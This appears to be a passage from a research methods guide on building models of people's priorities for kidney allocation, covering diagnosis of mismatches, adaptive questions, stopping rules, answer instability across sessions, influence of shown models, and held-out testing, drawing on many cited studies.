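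## Repeating the cycle and deciding when to stop

A model can still conflict with a person's own account after a round of questions and corrections. For example, a person may say that waiting time matters a great deal when their fitted weight on it is near zero. Researchers need to find the cause of the conflict before they ask for another correction.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

| Possible fault | Check | What it might reveal about waiting time |
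|---|---|---|
| Noisy answers | Repeat a few questions in which the feature matters | The person's choice changes when the same pair comes up again |
| Misunderstood label | Ask whether particular cases fit the label | The person also counts years on dialysis before joining the list |
| Missing feature | Ask for the reason behind a choice the model gets wrong | The person means urgency, which the scenarios don't mention |
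| Wrong model form | Fit another form and ask about pairs on which the two disagree | Waiting counts only from five years, and few patients had waited that long |
| Mistaken self-description | Show the person choices that conflict with their account | They stand by the choices and withdraw the statement |
| Ideal the person doesn't follow | Show the same choices and ask which they would change | They stand by the statement and want to change the choices |

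Working down the table in this order makes sense because repeating a question takes a few seconds, and comparing models is of little use if the person misreads a label. One changed answer proves little, though, since the person may really have changed their mind. Several faults can also occur together.

People often use the same label for different things. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, give the example of a "safe" car. A parent with young children may think of air bags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may think of brakes and roll bars. Their software describes cars and asks whether the person considers each one safe. It learns only as much of the person's definition as it needs to make a recommendation. If safety requires side air bags, and no car in the person's price range has them, the rest of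 the definition makes no difference. Kidney researchers could check "dependents" in the same way. Keswani and colleagues print one question that lists elderly dependents, while the larger kidney study counted children.

When a person's account differs from their choices, the data don't show whether they have described themselves wrongly or described an ideal they don't follow. Only the person can say whether they would rather change the account or the choices.

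### Asking where two models disagree

To test for a wrong model form, researchers need questions on which the candidate models make different predictions. In the kidney example, suppose a linear model gives 0.8 points for each dependent, while a threshold model gives a flat 0.8 points for having any dependents. Both give 0.1 points per life year.

| Patient A | Patient B | P(choose A), linear | P(choose A), threshold |
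|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent | None, but gains 12 more years | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 dependents | None, but gains 12 more years | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 dependents | None, but gains 20 more years | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The models make the same prediction for one dependent against none, so that question wouldn't help to choose between them. Their predictions differ for two against none, but one answer isn't enough. If both models start out equally plausible and the person chooses A, the probability of the linear model rises only from 0.50 to 0.60. Reaching a probability of 0.95 for either model would take about 37 such questions on average, assuming that one of the two is right. With four dependents against none, it would take about five.

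Unusual cases have also worked well in other research. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) used software to design experiments on how people choose between uncertain rewards. The designs that best separated the theories used more extreme reward probabilities than researchers normally pick. *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2018) collected data on five versions of a simple game and found that designs with high information gain made it possible, and cheaper, to tell which theory explained the players' behaviour.

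But a survey with only such questions can mislead. Suppose every question compares four dependents with none, and the person answers as the threshold model predicts. A linear model with 0.2 points per dependent makes the same predictions, because 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the researchers refit the linear model, it will match the answers and they will miss the threshold. Questions comparing one dependent with none prevent this mistake, even though the original models made the same predictions for them. The threshold model still gives 0.8 points for that difference, while the refitted linear model gives only 0.2.

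These questions also can't reveal a mistake that the two models share. If this person ignores dependents whenever a patient drinks heavily, both models are wrong about heavy drinkers, but software that looks for disagreements between the models may never ask about this. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a similar risk when software always asks about the option that currently looks best. The software may settle on an option that beats close alternatives but isn't the best overall. People may also decide extreme cases differently from ordinary ones. These are further reasons to keep most of the questions random.

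### Early systems that repeated the cycle

*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) builds the check for missing features into the learning process. The software suggests an option, such as a holiday itinerary, and the user improves it, which shows that they prefer the new version to the old one. The software then looks for weights consistent with every improvement so far. If none exist, it asks the user why the new version is better and adds the answer to the model as a new feature.

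The same check would work for kidneys. Suppose someone chooses a patient with two dependents over one with none who would gain ten more years. That means a dependent is worth more than five life years to them. Later they choose a patient with no dependents who would gain ten more years over one with three dependents, so a dependent must be worth less than 3.3 years. No weights fit both answers. If the software prompts them to explain, the person might say they had assumed that the patient with three dependents was older and the children nearly grown. The researchers could then add the children's ages to the scenarios.

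Teso and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. In one test, the users cared about 50 features and the software started with two. It found the best option for the median user after 41 rounds, by which time it had added about 30 features. Software that had all 50 from the start needed only 11 rounds, but software with a fixed 80% of them never found the best option.

Careless answers weaken this check because they can also rule out every set of weights. The software may then ask for a reason every time. Teso and colleagues did not see this happen, but their simulated users made only small errors. With real people, it would be better to repeat the conflicting questions before concluding that a feature is missing.

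The 2019 prototype by Allen and colleagues repeats the cycle with ordered rules. The user chooses between pairs of cars, and the software shows the order of importance it has inferred. The user might reply that price should rank above the number of seats, or that a medium-sized boot is worse than a big one. The software refits the model and shows it again until the user is satisfied. It treats each correction as a hard constraint, so no number of later choices can outweigh it. This suits someone stating a principle, but it also gives careless corrections the same force. Allen and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype in a user study.

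### WeBuildAI: a trained model against a handwritten one

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year working with people who had a stake in the resulting model. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food with organisations that can distribute it. It wanted an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. The study began with 23 donors, volunteers, staff members and employees of recipient organisations, and 15 people completed every individual session. They built their models as follows:

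1. Each person answered 40 to 50 random comparisons between two organisations, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and number of clients. Software fitted a linear model to the answers.
2. The person wrote a scoring rule by hand, tried it on three to five comparisons and adjusted it.
3. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.
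4. The person answered 50 new comparisons as a test. A researcher presented graphs of both models without saying which was which, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person. The person then picked the model that better represented their beliefs.

Ten people picked the trained model and five picked the one they had written. Among the 14 with complete results, the trained model predicted 83% of the test answers on average and the handwritten one 78%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the trained model, because many people had built it last. Before people chose, the researchers also showed them how well each model had predicted their answers, so their preferences are not independent evidence of quality.

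Writing a rule changed what some people believed. One volunteer realised that they had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. They decided that size should not matter and used new comparisons to test whether they could ignore it consistently. If they had only answered comparisons, their choices would probably have looked noisy, but the comparisons let them test their rule on more cases than they would have if they had only written it down.

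Each person's model then ranked the possible recipients of a donation, and the software combined the rankings using a points system. On 1,760 past donations, the combined models distributed food more evenly than the staff had, with slightly shorter trips. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) cites this voting scheme as one way to govern AI systems that many people build together.

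### Asking again only when accuracy drops

All these systems take a lot of the person's time. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, try to save some of it by going back to the person only when something seems to have gone wrong. Their system, CLIPR, helps a language model make household decisions, such as which drink to bring someone. It works like this:

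1. The language model asks the user a limited number of questions and turns the answers into written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold".
2. It makes decisions in batches using those rules, and the user accepts or corrects each decision.
3. At regular intervals, the software compares the latest batch's accuracy with the average so far. If accuracy is unusually low, the language model considers whether the rules have a gap.
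4. If it thinks they do, it asks the user a question and drafts new rules.
5. The software adopts the new rules only if they are at least as accurate as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

"Unusually low" means more than a set number of standard deviations below the average, usually 1.5. Suppose five batches score 80%, 90%, 80%, 90% and 50%. Their average is 78% and their standard deviation is about 15 points, so the cutoff is 56% and the last batch triggers a review. Because the method only detects falls in accuracy, it misses a model that has been poor all along. If every batch scored 50%, the software would review only the first batch, which it always reviews.

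Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks with simulated users, and averaged the results over four language models. CLIPR was as accurate as the best alternative on the first set (83%) and more accurate on the other two (48% against 44%, and 67% against 60%). Compared with CIPHER, a system that learns from every correction, it made as many as 96% fewer calls to the language model. In another test, the simulated users deliberately gave misleading answers. The check in step 5 rejected 25 of the 33 resulting rule changes, which left accuracy 2 to 11 points higher than without the check.

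In a study with 30 people, CLIPR made 84% of kitchen decisions correctly when the tasks resembled the examples it started from. On these tasks, the open-ended questioning method of Li, Tamkin and colleagues got 70% right and CIPHER got 61%. On less familiar tasks, CLIPR's lead over the questioning method shrank to two points, which was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately.

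The method would be harder to use for decisions about kidneys. It assumes that the person's priorities are stable and that they judge every decision, and judging every decision would take about as much effort as answering more scenarios. Step 5 can also reject a correction that the person is right to make, just as a test on held-out choices can reject a slider setting that the person is right to choose.

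### When to stop

Researchers also need a rule for ending the cycle. Each of the common ones can hide a problem.

| Stop when | What this can hide |
|---|---|
| The person is satisfied | They may be tired, or may endorse a description that predicts badly |
| The weights stop changing | The model may have the wrong form, or may still be imprecise |
| Accuracy on held-out choices stops rising | There may be too few of these choices to show a gain, and the person may still reject the model |
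| The question budget runs out | The model may be far from finished |

Stable weights can still be wrong. The person who gives 0.8 points for having any dependents is an example. If researchers fit a linear model to this person's choices between patients with zero, one or two dependents, the weight settles at about 0.4 per dependent, however many questions they ask. That is too low for the first dependent, who adds 0.8 points, and too high for the second, who adds none.

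The estimated weights can also stop changing while they are still imprecise. Suppose the software stops once no single answer could change the weight on dependents by more than 0.05. If all the questions resemble the pair from the start, in which A has two more dependents and B would gain ten more years, it stops after 29 answers. Even if we know the weight on life years, the true weight on dependents could still be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2.

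*Hitting the Target* (2021) compared 13 stopping rules for software that asks people to label data. Some stopped while accuracy was still rising quickly, others stopped long after it had levelled off, and only six stopped in every test. Measuring accuracy on held-out choices is more informative, but one person supplies few of them. With only 20, each choice changes measured accuracy by five percentage points, so a two-point improvement won't show.

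A budget at least protects the person's time, and researchers can combine it with other rules. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) offers a choice between a maximum number of questions and a target accuracy. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) sets a minimum amount of information that each question must be expected to provide, and stops when no question meets its minimum. In the earlier table of four possible questions about dependents, a minimum of 0.1 bits would leave only the last one worth asking. But the software calculates expected information using its current model, so if that model has the wrong form, the software may stop before asking the question that would have exposed the fault.

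Researchers who only need a good decision can often stop sooner. Boutilier and colleagues look at the worst-case loss. Suppose the answers so far show that each additional dependent is worth between 3 and 8.3 life years, and the choice is between a patient with two more dependents and one who would gain ten more years. Choosing the patient with more dependents could lose the equivalent of at most 4 life years, while choosing the other could lose up to 6.6. If a loss of 4 is acceptable, researchers can choose the patient with more dependents without narrowing the range further.

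*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) uses probabilities instead of the worst case to decide when to stop. In its simulations, people looked for the best of 11 or 15 options by saying how many times better one option was than another. The software stopped when it calculated at least a 90% probability that its choice was no more than 5% worse than the best, or when it reached a maximum number of questions. On average, this reduced the number of questions asked after a fixed opening set by 11% to 36%.

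The 90% figure depends on the assumed level of noise in people's answers. With a cautious assumption, the choice missed the 5% target in fewer than 10% of the runs that stopped early. With a more optimistic assumption and very noisy answers, it missed the target in about 17%. Between 30% and 72% of runs reached the maximum number of questions without meeting the standard, so Calvo Pascual and Mazurek have the software report why it stopped. This is good practice for any stopping rule, because a model that met the standard after 60 questions is very different from one that only ran out of questions.

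A kidney model has to handle future patients as well as one known set, so it needs a stricter standard. A reasonable rule would be to set a budget and stop early only if more answers no longer improve predictions, no plausible rival model makes very different decisions, and the person has looked at several predictions without finding one they would reverse.

### When the disagreement remains

Sometimes the researchers find no fault in the questions or the model, but the person still rejects what their choices imply. Someone then has to decide whether the final model should follow the person's choices or their own account.

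The argument for relying on choices is that they force people to face trade-offs. It is easy to say that the neediest organisation should come first, but harder to send a volunteer on an hour's drive to get there. One staff member at 412 Food Rescue wrote a rule that favoured areas with low incomes and high poverty, while her comparisons put more weight on travel time. She picked the model trained on her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Choices also predicted slightly better than instructions in Ellis and Huang's lottery study.

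A person's considered statements may be a better guide than their choices, because a choice can be a mistake by the person's own standards. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a shelter director picked the rule he had written over the trained model, although the rule predicted 76% of his test answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. Other participants rejected their trained models because they disagreed with patterns the models had learned, such as giving ever more weight to larger organisations.

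Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, provide experimental evidence that people sometimes side with their principles. Participants said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then chose between lotteries. The earlier example of someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X breaks such a rule. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, participants could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments like this involve some "education" or "preaching", so a few people may have changed their answers to do what they thought the researchers expected. Rules of consistency are also easier to accept than a claim about whether drinkers deserve lower priority.

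In reflective equilibrium, people revise their principles and judgments together, without deciding in advance which should prevail. *Justice After Identity* (2026) attributes the method to the philosopher John Rawls and includes background theories among the things to revise. No single rule is the foundation for everything else. According to *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), a judgment counts as considered only if the person did not make it in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. The background theories need support that is largely independent of the moral judgments they help to assess.

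Suppose someone believes that past drinking should not count, but their choices consistently give drinkers lower priority. The researchers show them four of these choices. The person reverses two, which they had made in a hurry. They keep the other two because those patients were still drinking, and medical evidence about the risk to the new kidney supports those choices. They then narrow their principle, so that past drinking doesn't count if the patient has quit. The researchers replace the two reversed answers, add a feature for whether the patient has quit, and ask new questions to test the revised principle. Lee and colleagues had people alternate between comparisons and rule-writing for this reason, and the volunteer who decided to ignore size went through much the same process.

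*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. But stable preferences aren't necessarily the only reasonable ones. People who see different cases, or the same cases in a different order, may settle on different principles, so whoever picks the cases has some influence over the result. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could generate counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments. But if everyone used the same model, it might nudge them all towards the same principles. The cycle also has no natural end point because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, people judge from the preferences they hold at the time.

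If the person still can't reconcile their choices with their statements, it seems better to keep two versions of the model, as with slider corrections, because an average would represent neither. The version based on choices suits prediction. The considered statements are the better basis for a system that acts on the person's behalf, provided the person has seen which decisions they would change and still stands by them. When the two versions recommend different patients, the system can refer the case to a human. 412 Food Rescue went further and left every final decision to its staff, which nearly all the participants welcomed.

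## Handling answers that change over time

The procedure so far treats a person's choices as evidence about a single set of priorities. But people who see the same scenario twice, a few days apart, sometimes choose differently. The change may come from a slip, a close call, or a new opinion, and the model builder should handle each case differently.

### Measuring change

The most direct check is to repeat some scenarios. Response stability is the share of times that a person gives their own more common answer:

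response stability = times the person gave their more common answer ÷ times they saw the scenario

It is 1 for someone who never changes their answer and 0.5 for someone who chooses each patient half the time. It ignores the order of the answers, though. Suppose two people see the same pair twice in each of five sessions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability |
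|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | B, B | 0.6 |
| Second person | A, B | B, A | B, B | A, B | B, A | 0.6 |

The first person seems to have changed their mind after the second session, while the second person seems to have been undecided throughout. Repeating a scenario within a session, as well as across sessions, can distinguish a change of mind from indecision.

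The second person's priorities may not have changed at all, since a Bradley–Terry model predicts some inconsistency on close calls even with constant weights.

Model stability uses all the answers, not just the repeated ones. Researchers fit a separate model to each session, then compare the models' predictions on a large set of random pairs. Keswani and colleagues correct for agreement that would happen by chance:

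model stability = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two session models agree on 83% of pairs, and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is 0.33 ÷ 0.50, or 0.66. Two models can disagree even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers are too few to estimate the weights precisely.

### The same questions in ten sessions

Boerstler and colleagues ran two ten-session kidney studies and analysed the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. The 52 gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated scenarios and 86% to 88% of the time on the three divisive ones. Only five of them never changed an answer.

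The best predictor of whether people departed from their usual answer was how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own fitted weights. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since on the divisive scenarios people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer, compared with 9 or 10 seconds otherwise. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since the patients in one of the easy scenarios differed on all five features. This is a problem for model builders because close calls also reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another.

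The researchers also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. As a baseline, they answered the same scenarios using a fixed ordered rule, applied without mistakes, and fitted session models to those answers. The table shows the average agreement between logistic regression models.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
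| Same person, different sessions | 85% | 83% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 80% | 78% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 90% | 89% |

Models of the same person disagreed on 15% to 17% of pairs, while models of a rule that never changed disagreed on 10% or 11%. More than half of the apparent change could therefore come from the small number of answers per session. Boerstler and colleagues interpret the rest as evidence that people changed how they decided. The rest could also come from people who kept the same priorities but answered inconsistently when the options were close, which the fixed rule never did.

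People agreed with themselves only about five points more than with other people. The gap would probably be larger if both comparisons used equally precise models. The comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which are more precise than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

### Four groups of participants

The larger study by Keswani and colleagues used the same approach with 404 people over three to five sessions. The six repeated scenarios appeared twice in each session of 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. People departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when the scenario involved more trade-offs.

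People whose fitted models used more features also gave less stable responses. The researchers measured how widely importance was spread across features with entropy, which is 0 if one feature has all the importance, 0.69 if two share it equally, and 2.08 if all eight do. Response stability was 0.117 lower for each additional unit of entropy, so the stability of someone who relied equally on two features would be about 0.08 lower than that of someone who relied on one.

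This result may be partly an artefact. When a person answers carelessly, the fitted model gives small weights to features they ignore, so they appear to use more features than they do. Careless answers also shrink the fitted weights, so more pairs look like close calls. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this second problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same size, and still found that people were less consistent on close calls.

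Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median of each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features from the start, and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also moved towards the most important one |
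| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and kept changing how much each one counted |

The two middle groups can exist because the six repeated scenarios are only a small sample. Someone may change how they decide without reversing any of their answers, or may keep the same priorities but reverse several because those scenarios were close calls.

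Splitting at the median labels about half the people unstable, however consistent everyone is. The measure of model stability adds up the results for each pair of consecutive sessions instead of averaging them, so someone with three sessions has two results to add and someone with five has four. Without an adjustment, people who attended fewer sessions would be more likely to count as unstable.

The last group, with unstable answers, many apparent features and shifting weights, is the hardest to interpret. Its members may have been rethinking their priorities, or weighing each case separately without trying to be consistent, but careless answering would produce the same pattern. They also answered faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models, which fits carelessness somewhat better. The reported correlation between session number and the cumulative shift in this group's weights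 is strong (0.74), but it is weak evidence of a trend because a cumulative measure can only rise.

There is better evidence that some people really changed. Session models agreed less often as the gap between sessions grew, which would not happen if all the disagreement were constant random noise. But the correlation was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement over a week or two seems to have little to do with the passage of time.

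### How instability affects prediction

Keswani and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 0.16 higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one, and 0.11 higher than in the two middle groups. Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't reliably repeat. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, had a gap of only 0.05 between the least and most stable groups when trained on half of everyone's answers, but it made more errors than the small network in every group.

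They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, error clearly grew with the number of questions since training for models trained on session 1, 3 or 4. For session 2, the increase was not quite statistically significant. The next table shows how many percentage points error rose between the first ten and the last ten questions of a 60-question session following training, estimated from the regression in the paper's appendix.

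| Answers / session models | Trained on session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable / stable | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Stable / unstable | −0.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | −0.9 |
| Unstable / stable | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.9 |
| Unstable / unstable | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Error therefore grew in other groups too, and the least stable group did not consistently have the largest increase. The increases were also small compared with the initial gap between groups. For models trained on the first session, the least stable group's error was already about ten points higher than the most stable group's when the test period began. Refitting the model more often would remove only a small part of that gap.

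Rising error in later sessions doesn't prove that people's priorities changed, because they may have answered less carefully over time. Researchers could check by training the model on the last session and predicting the earlier ones. If priorities drifted, error should be higher for sessions further back, but if later answers were only noisier, the earliest sessions should be the easiest to predict.

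### Fatigue or a settled view

The people with stable answers used fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues give two explanations, and the choices alone don't show which is correct. Tired people may look only at the features they care about most to save effort, in which case a model should probably follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or people may start with a complicated approach and simplify it as they work out what matters to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide.

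The timing of the change might hint at its cause. Sessions averaged about 22 minutes, long enough for attention to fade. If people were tiring, they should use fewer features towards the end of a session and recover by the start of the next. If they had settled on a view, the change should persist into the next session, but it would also persist if they were bored with the whole study.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Researchers could show someone two conflicting answers they gave to the same scenario, without saying which came later, and ask which they stand by and why. Someone who had stopped reading the line about waiting time might go back to the earlier answer, while someone who had decided that waiting time shouldn't count could explain what had persuaded them. Researchers could also use the method of Wojtowicz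 and colleagues, in which people correct a guess about their reasons after each choice, in every session to see whether a change in the weights came with a change in the reasons.

However, people's reasons are not always accurate, and giving them can affect the preference. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) asked 32 people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes to explain their choice. On some trials, the screen showed the rejected face as though they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time on only 17% of these trials, and otherwise explained a choice they hadn't made.

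Later that day, participants rated all the faces, and 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher those 25 rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected.

| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
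| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a choice they had really made strengthened people's preference, and explaining one they hadn't made weakened it, but neither effect was detectable two weeks later. Moral views about kidneys may not change in the same way as tastes in faces, but it still seems safer to ask for reasons after the repeated scenarios in a session, and to wait a while before testing whether the person has changed.

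### Which answers to follow

Suppose a model builder fits a weight on dependents separately for each of five sessions, and two people have the same five weights in a different order.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the earlier pair, A has two more dependents, B would gain ten more years, and each life year is worth 0.1 points. The latest weight gives a 0.35 probability of choosing A, while the average gives 0.50. Using the latest weight is reasonable for the first person, whose weights fall steadily, but for the second it would give too much influence to whatever happened in session 5.

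Five unrelated numbers steadily rise or fall only one time in 60, so the first person's trend is unlikely to be chance. With three sessions, this would happen one time in three, so they can show that someone's answers vary but are rarely enough to establish a trend.

| Option | When it is defensible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use the latest answers | The change is steady, or the person confirms it | Treating tiredness or a passing mood as a new opinion |
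| Average all the sessions | Answers vary with no clear direction | Describing a compromise that the person never held |
| Discount noisy answers | There are signs of carelessness, such as failed attention checks | Losing informative answers to close calls |
| Show the person their inconsistencies | The stakes are high and the person is willing to reconsider | Pushing them to be consistent for its own sake |
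| Ask again later | The person still seems to be forming a view | Taking more of their time, with no guarantee that they will settle |

Software exists for several of these options. Keswani and colleagues cite methods that give recent choices more weight and others designed to handle noisy answers. Each method assumes a particular kind of change, so the model builder has to identify the kind of change before choosing one.

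In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to classify unstable answers. They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same AI response to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified the cases by their content, without asking the people involved. In 25 cases, they judged that the person had no real preference to measure. One person, for example, rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In 14 others, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. They recommend excluding or downweighting answers of the first kind. For the second kind, they recommend improving the questions and interpreting the answers cautiously. Choices about kidneys always involve something that could matter, so more of the changes in those answers may be of the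 second kind.

Discarding inconsistent answers can also change the conclusion. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

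A milder approach is to keep only strong preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. There were 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. In a kidney model, dropping weak preferences would also remove most of the close decisions, leaving the trade-offs poorly measured.

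It seems reasonable to start by fitting one model to all the sessions, and to give later answers more weight only if the answers show a clear trend that the person endorses. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that 80% to 90% stability may be good enough for low-stakes decisions, but not for allocating kidneys. Kidney allocation justifies showing people their conflicting answers and asking them again after a delay. Some people will remain inconsistent only because they are indifferent between the two patients, which is another reason to offer a "cannot decide" option.

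### Whether seeing a model changes later answers

A person has to see a model to correct it, and seeing it may change their later choices. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with kidney decisions by giving people random assessments of their priorities and telling them that an AI had made them.

In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and then made the same ten choices again. The statement had no detectable effect. In the next two studies, 322 and 369 people read the statement before making any kidney choices. This time it said that one feature mattered more to them than the other. The table shows how often they then chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

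| Supposed source of the assessment | No assessment | Told they favour life expectancy | Told they favour dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (second study) | 45% | 56% | 40% |
| AI (third study) | 40% | 45% | 42% |
| "Expert psychologists" (third study) | 40% | 60% | 42% |

Only the psychologists' statement about life expectancy had a clear effect. The AI's version fell just short of statistical significance in the second study and further short in the third. Statements about dependents had no detectable effect, whether they came from the psychologists or the AI. Attitudes to AI may have changed since 2020, so people might now trust its assessments more.

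The first study suggests that people who have already answered 60 questions may be harder to influence. But its choices were unusually simple, with one patient always having 20 years to live and no dependents, so people could easily settle on a rule. A model fitted to someone's real choices may also be more persuasive than a random statement, because most of it will look familiar. If the person accepts the model's mistakes along with the rest, their later choices may start to match those mistakes.

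Political studies suggest that even well-established opinions can shift. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about people's own survey answers made them see themselves, at least momentarily, as more open to competing candidates. Chan and colleagues cite other political research in which such effects lasted, especially when people had explained the view they were told they held.

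Showing people a model's calculations while they answer the questions seems even riskier. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game and asked them which of two routes was better. Some people saw the points each route had earned, while others saw how far each fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but each group's choices moved towards the model that matched its display. If a kidney survey showed each patient's score under a linear model, people might start choosing as though they were adding up points, and the linear model would then appear to describe them well.

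Researchers can guard against this by collecting the test choices before showing the person the model. To find out whether seeing the model changes people's priorities, they could show it to a random half of the participants and retest everyone about two weeks later. If the half who saw it had moved closer to its predictions than the others, including on points where the model was originally wrong, seeing it would have influenced their priorities.

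## Testing the model on choices it has not seen

A model that predicts 90% of a person's held-out choices may have learned little about that person, because a model with no information about them might score 88% on the same questions. If the person answers inconsistently, 90% might also be about as high as any model could score. A good test therefore measures both the score a model can get without personal information and the highest score the person's inconsistency allows.

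### A test protocol

1. Set the test choices aside before fitting anything. They should be a random sample of the ordinary questions. Every repeat of a scenario belongs on the same side of the split, because a model that has already seen the answer can simply reproduce it.
2. Tune the settings on other people. These include the strength of any penalty, the precision of a slider and the form of the model.
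3. Score each person separately, then average the scores and report how much they vary.
4. Compare the average with chance, with a model of the average person, and with a model fitted to the person's choices alone.

A test question can also be too easy if the model has already seen the answer to a nearly identical one. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) predicted people's survey answers from long interviews. They checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question, and removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had more or less asked already.

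Tuning on the test choices can inflate a score a lot. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that would all score 80% in the long run, and measures each on 20 choices. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average. Real settings make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. In their study of ratings of AI responses, Chen and colleagues avoided this inflation by splitting participants into ten groups. They chose every setting using nine of the groups, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group.

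Scoring the model separately for each person stops those who answered the most questions from dominating the result. It can also show that a correction made the model better for some people and worse for others, which an overall average would hide.

The two baselines show how much a person's choices and corrections each improve the predictions. Suppose the average-person model gets 78% of the test choices right, the choices-only model gets 83%, and the model with corrections gets 84%. The person's choices then added five percentage points, and their corrections added one. Researchers should fit the average-person model to everyone except the person being tested, and make it as accurate as they can. Otherwise, a gain that seems to come from personal information may come from fixing a fault that affects everyone's predictions.

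### Testing a correction

A correction needs to be tested on cases the person had not seen when they made it. Suppose a model predicts 16 of 20 choices correctly, and the person writes an exception for each of the four errors. The model now predicts all 20 correctly, even if none of the exceptions applies to any other case.

Hyk and Saisubramanian's accuracy check rejects new rules if they do worse on decisions the user has already judged. This stops an update from breaking something that worked, but it can't show that the new rules will work on new decisions. The gains that Wojtowicz and colleagues measured from verbal corrections are better evidence, though some of the sentences people corrected may have contained information about the choice being predicted.

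Test choices collected before the person sees the model can't be influenced by it, but they may not reflect a correction that came from a change of mind. It therefore seems best to collect a second set after the correction. If the correction improves the model's predictions on the earlier set, this suggests that it describes how the person was already deciding. If predictions improve only on the later set, the person has changed, either because they reconsidered or because the model influenced them.

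### The ceiling set by inconsistency

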